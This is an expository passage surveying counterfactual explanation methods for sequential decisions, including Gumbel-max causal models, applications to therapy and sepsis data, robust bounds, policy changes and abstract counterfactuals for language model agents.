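A single hidden number is enough when the patient can only be well or ill. For more than two outcomes, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a causal model from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019). To check treatment policies that a computer had learned, Oberst and Sontag proposed simulating how real patients' episodes would have gone under those policies, so that doctors could review the cases where the outcome changed most.

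In a Gumbel-max model, each possible next state gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution. The state with the highest score occurs. Over many repetitions, the frequency of each state matches its probability. To infer the random numbers behind a real episode, a program can draw many sets and keep those that would have produced the real outcome. It then reuses those numbers with the probabilities for a different action.

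The model has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose a patient's condition became "fair" after one treatment. It could have become "poor" under another treatment only if switching treatments multiplies the probability of "poor" by a larger factor than the probability of "fair".

### Therapy sessions and intensive care

Tsirtsis and colleagues tried their method on data from a clinical trial of treatments for depression. They used the records of 73 patients who had 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the session's theme, which therapists chose from a list of 11.

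Allowing three changes made only a modest difference for most patients, but the expected outcome improved by more than 3% for a fifth of all patients. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most therapists' choices were almost optimal in retrospect.

For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The suggested changes were mostly at sessions 10, 13 and 16. At session 10, the patient's depression was getting worse again after a partial recovery. The changes often replaced work on changing thought patterns with behavioural activation, which encourages people to take up rewarding activities. A psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, because patients with severe symptoms have trouble working on their thought patterns.

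These results depend on probabilities estimated from very little data. Five levels and 11 themes make 55 combinations, and 73 patients with at most 20 sessions each provide fewer than 27 sessions per combination on average. Therapists may also have chosen themes for reasons that aren't in the records. If they used behavioural activation with patients who already seemed ready to recover, the model would overestimate the technique's effect.

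Many medical measurements, such as blood pressure, are continuous. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) extends the method to such data. It uses models in which we can work out the exact luck behind each outcome, just as we worked out our loan applicant's thrift from their income and savings. Every alternative sequence of actions then has only one possible result.

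This removes the averaging but makes the search harder. Dynamic programming relies on reusing the value calculated for each state, but with continuous measurements almost every sequence of actions leads to a new state. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no method can solve every case quickly. They use A* search, which explores the most promising sequences first. The search estimates an upper limit on what each unfinished sequence could still achieve, which guarantees that it will find the best sequence if it finishes. Episodes of 12 steps with up to three changes had more than three million possible sequences, but the search was equivalent to checking about 7,400.

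Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez applied the method to 15,992 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, doctors chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. When up to three of these choices were changed, the median counterfactual improvement was 5% in a standard organ-failure score, added up over the episode. The improvement was at least 15% for 176 patients, about 1% of the total. They suggest that experts look more closely at these cases. That seems the right use for the results, since an unusually large improvement could mean either that the treatment was poor or that the model is wrong about that patient.

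### Models that no data can tell apart

Every result so far depends on how the causal model represents luck, and data can't show whether it does so correctly. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real action | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Alternative action | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The real action led to outcome 2. To infer what the alternative would have led to, we can divide a line from 0 to 1, for each action, into segments as long as the probabilities of the outcomes. The outcome is the one whose segment contains a hidden number, which is the same for both actions. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the hidden number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and the alternative would have led to outcome 3. But if we swap the last two segments, it would have led to outcome 4.

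Both versions produce the same outcome probabilities under each action, so no experiment could tell them apart. The Gumbel-max model also produces these probabilities, but the counterfactual probabilities it gives are 77% for outcome 2 and 23% for outcome 4.

Oberst and Sontag argue that some of these answers are less reasonable than others. The alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged, so it would be strange if taking that action changed the outcome from 2 to 3. Counterfactual stability rules this out. With only two outcomes, stability leaves one possible answer, which is why we could calculate exact chances for our patient. Models other than Gumbel-max can also be stable when there are more than two outcomes.

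Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore calculate the lowest and highest probabilities that any compatible model could give. In Oberst and Sontag's example, if we assume nothing about luck, the chances of outcomes 2, 3 and 4 could each be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Lally and colleagues narrow such ranges by assuming stability and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that seeing an outcome happen can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and seeing that a possible outcome didn't happen can't make it more likely. The table shows what their formulas give for this example under both assumptions.

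| Model of luck | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Segments in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gumbel-max | 77% | 0% | 23% |
| Any model that meets both conditions | 50–100% | 0% | 0–50% |

The Gumbel-max answer falls within the ranges here, but it doesn't always. In an example from Lally and colleagues, an episode could have moved to any of three states and moved to the second. From a different starting state, the probability of moving to the third state was 60%. The Gumbel-max model raises this to 65%, even though the real episode could have moved to the third state and didn't.

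With a range for every probability, a program can choose the policy that does best in the worst case. Lally and colleagues compared such policies with Gumbel-max policies on simulated tasks, including crossing a grid, treating sepsis and flying an aircraft. In the least favourable compatible model, their policies scored higher on all five tasks, averaging 1,660 on sepsis compared with −85 for the Gumbel-max policy. This shows how much someone could lose by trusting the wrong model, but policies optimised for the worst case should score higher there. When they instead averaged over many compatible models, the Gumbel-max policy did better on one sepsis episode that had ended badly, although neither policy reliably improved on what actually happened.

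Caution also makes the explanations less informative. On a version of the grid where moves often went wrong, the ranges were 55 percentage points wide on average. The cautious policy often repeated the factual actions because no change was guaranteed to help.

In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) extend their earlier work to allow for errors in estimating the probabilities from limited data. They look for the fewest changes that would raise the expected score to a chosen level under every compatible causal model and every set of probabilities that fits the data. They compare such a set of changes to an actual cause in Halpern and Pearl's sense, since it would have altered the result and fewer changes would not have been enough.

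In one example, an agent crossing a grid walks into a fire. If it had changed only its second move, it would usually have avoided the fire but would never have reached the goal. With two changes, including the move that led into the fire, it would have reached the goal more than 60% of the time. The explanation of what went wrong therefore depends on whether the foil is avoiding the fire or reaching the goal.

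With probabilities learned from 100,000 simulated episodes, the method usually needed only slightly more changes than with the true probabilities. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed, particularly on the aircraft task and the more predictable grid. A user who trusted it might conclude that one different action would have prevented a failure when that was true only under the model's assumptions about chance. These simulations provided plenty of data, however, and Lally and colleagues would get much wider ranges from a trial with 73 patients.

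Continuous models have a similar problem. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that if each measurement has its own source of luck, which can be worked out exactly from the measurement, any two models that fit the data perfectly will give the same counterfactuals. But this result still depends on an assumption about how luck works that data can't confirm.

### When the real episode stops mattering

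Even if we accept the Gumbel-max model, its answer may not be about the original case. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that the real episode can lose its influence on the counterfactual path as the two diverge.

Suppose a patient in intensive care had a 50% chance of moving to an ordinary ward and a 50% chance of dying, and moved to the ward. In the counterfactual episode, better treatment meant that the patient was already at home, with a 50% chance of staying there and a 50% chance of going back to hospital as an emergency. The two situations have no possible next state in common. The Gumbel-max model gives each state its own random number, so the outcome in intensive care provides no information about what would happen at home. The counterfactual probability of staying at home is therefore 50%, as it would be for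 any patient at home. From this point on, the explanation is an ordinary forecast, although it still looks like a statement about this patient.

Kazemi and colleagues respond by restricting the search to counterfactual paths that can reach, within a set number of steps, a situation in which the real episode still affects the probabilities. Raising this limit allows better outcomes but lets the explanation move further from the real episode.

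They tested this on three simulated tasks. On a four-by-four grid where the agent had fallen into a dangerous square, no improvement was possible with a limit of six steps or fewer, but the agent could reach the goal with a limit of seven. For a sepsis patient whose treatment had been mediocre, a limit of three steps allowed the best possible result. For a patient who had died, the limit had to be much looser, because avoiding death meant changing the first few treatments and so moving far from the real episode. We may therefore learn least about an individual case when explaining a disaster.

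The third task shows that the restriction can exclude an obvious explanation. In a simulated epidemic, one person out of ten was infected and the agent did nothing for seven steps. Vaccinating that person at the start would have ended the epidemic, since vaccination removes people from the simulation. But this leads so far from what happened that the method finds it only when the restriction is off. Most people would still want to hear it. Telling users which parts of an explanation are forecasts might be better than leaving those parts out.

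The later work on ranges also changes how we should read the 50% for the patient at home. Across all compatible models, the chance of staying at home could be anything from 0 to 100%, because luck in intensive care and luck at home might be closely related. A patient with a strong immune system, for example, would probably do well in both places. The Gumbel-max model assumes that the two kinds of luck are unrelated.

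### Changing the policy

We can also ask how an agent should change its policy, rather than what would have happened in one episode. Kobialka and colleagues (2025), as described by Gigante and colleagues, look for the smallest policy change that gives the agent a high probability of reaching a desirable state.

Suppose the doctor's policy is always to give a low dose, and the hospital wants no more than a 30% chance that a patient who is ill on Monday will be ill on Wednesday. The first table in this section gives these results:

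| Policy | Chance of being ill on Wednesday |
|---|---|
| Always a low dose | 44% |
| High dose on Monday only | 32% |
| High dose on Tuesday if still ill | 26% |
| High dose whenever the patient is ill | 23% |

Changing the rule for Tuesday is enough, but changing the rule for Monday isn't. If the policy can't depend on the day, the hospital needs the last option. If the doctor can choose at random, an even smaller change is enough, because giving ill patients the high dose about 56% of the time lowers the chance to 30%.

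The question is about future patients, so the probabilities in the table are enough to answer it without a model of luck, and a trial could check the answer. The objections to the Gumbel-max model therefore don't apply. But we can't use the answer to work out what would have happened to the patient who was ill all three days. A hospital revising its guidelines is asking about the policy, while a family that wants to know whether a different dose would have saved someone is asking about one episode.

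Two policies could differ in hundreds of rules and still produce the same behaviour, if those rules cover states the agent never reaches. Changing the rule for patients who are well on Monday, for example, would make no difference here, because all of these patients start out ill. A useful measure of how close or how diverse policies are would have to depend on how often the agent reaches the states where they differ.

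### Agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its policy by trial and error, so there may be no written rules to change. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and groups them by whether they explain a single action, a sequence or the whole policy. Saulières, citing Gajcin and Dusparic, notes that counterfactual explanations are under-represented in this field.

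For a single action, a counterfactual can work as it does for a classifier, as in "the taxi would have turned left if it had been on the other side of the river". But a distance based on features can be misleading. The two banks may be 50 metres apart on the map but half an hour apart by road if the nearest bridge is far away. In a board game, adding one piece changes the board very little but may produce a position that no legal sequence of moves can reach. For an agent, it often makes more sense to measure proximity by the number of actions needed to get from one state to the other.

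Limiting the number of changed actions avoids impossible states, because every counterfactual episode starts where the real one did and follows the rules of the task. However, it doesn't keep the episodes similar, because one early change can alter every later state. Under this limit, a slightly higher dose and a completely different drug also count as equally large changes.

Kazemi and colleagues point out the related problem that repeating the real actions may make no sense once the paths have diverged. If a doctor resuscitated a patient on Thursday, the method counts resuscitation that day as "no change", even in a counterfactual episode where the patient doesn't need it, and counts leaving it out as one of the k allowed changes.

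This research has largely not tested whether such explanations help the people who made the decisions. Tsirtsis and colleagues recommended a study in which therapists see counterfactuals for their own sessions. The two larger evaluations by Lally and colleagues measure scores in simulations. Those scores show how good the alternative actions are, but not whether anyone learns from them.

### Language model agents

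When a language model acts as an agent, its actions are strings of tokens (words or parts of words), and the same string can mean different things in different situations. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* with an adventure game. The agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle instead, where option 2 is to face the lion.

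Earlier methods apply the Gumbel-max model to each token. When an agent chooses "2", they infer that the random noise for "2" was high and make "2" more likely in the new scene too. If "2" meant hiding from a bear in the first scene but means confronting a lion in the new one, they predict that an agent that hid from the bear is more likely than usual to confront the lion. They also can't infer the noise for an option that didn't exist in the first scene.

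Pona and colleagues add a variable for what the action means, such as whether it is cautious or courageous. Their method then has three steps:

1. Infer the luck behind the meaning of the real action, which was cautious.
2. Use it to predict how likely the agent would be to act cautiously in the new scene.
3. Divide that probability among the cautious options according to how likely the agent would normally be to choose each of them.

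Suppose the agent would normally choose the three options in the lion scene with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and only option 2 is courageous. If step 2 gives a 90% chance of caution, options 1 and 3 split that 90% in their original 3-to-2 ratio, getting 54% and 36%. Option 2 drops to the remaining 10%.

An expert can supply the categories, or a second language model can extract them from samples of text. The method only needs to sample the agent's outputs, so it works without access to the model's internals, but taking enough samples can require a lot of computation.

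Pona and colleagues tested it on two writing tasks. In the first, they altered the language model GPT-2 XL so that its biographies of men would read more like biographies of women, and asked how 250 of them would then have continued. They aimed to change the gender but not the profession. In the second, they replaced the last token of a prompt based on a Reddit comment and checked whether the continuation expressed the same emotion. The table shows how often the most likely category changed when it should have stayed the same.

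| Task and model | By token | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Profession, GPT-2 XL | 40% | 4% |
| Emotion, GPT-2 XL | 32% | 2% |
| Emotion, Llama 3.2 1B | 37% | 5% |

When a second language model chose the categories, the improvement was smaller. For emotions with Llama, the rate fell only from 67% to 41%.

Some of this success is to be expected, because the method uses the category to choose the text and the test then checks that same category. The tests show that the method keeps the meaning constant, but not that the agent would really have acted this way. The token-based answer may even be more accurate in one respect. If a program draws its tokens by the Gumbel-max method, that answer is what it would have produced with the same random numbers. Most people who ask about the lion, though, want to know whether the agent is cautious.

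The answer also depends on which meaning the user chooses. Hiding from a bear is cautious, but it might also be selfish if the agent leaves a companion behind, and explaining it as selfish could lead to a different predicted action in the jungle. Pona and colleagues also used a collection of text-based games annotated for whether each action causes physical harm, is dishonest or seeks power. They present these only as illustrations, with a small model and one choice at a time. In a long task, each counterfactual action would change what the agent reads next, so the real episode could lose its influence here too.
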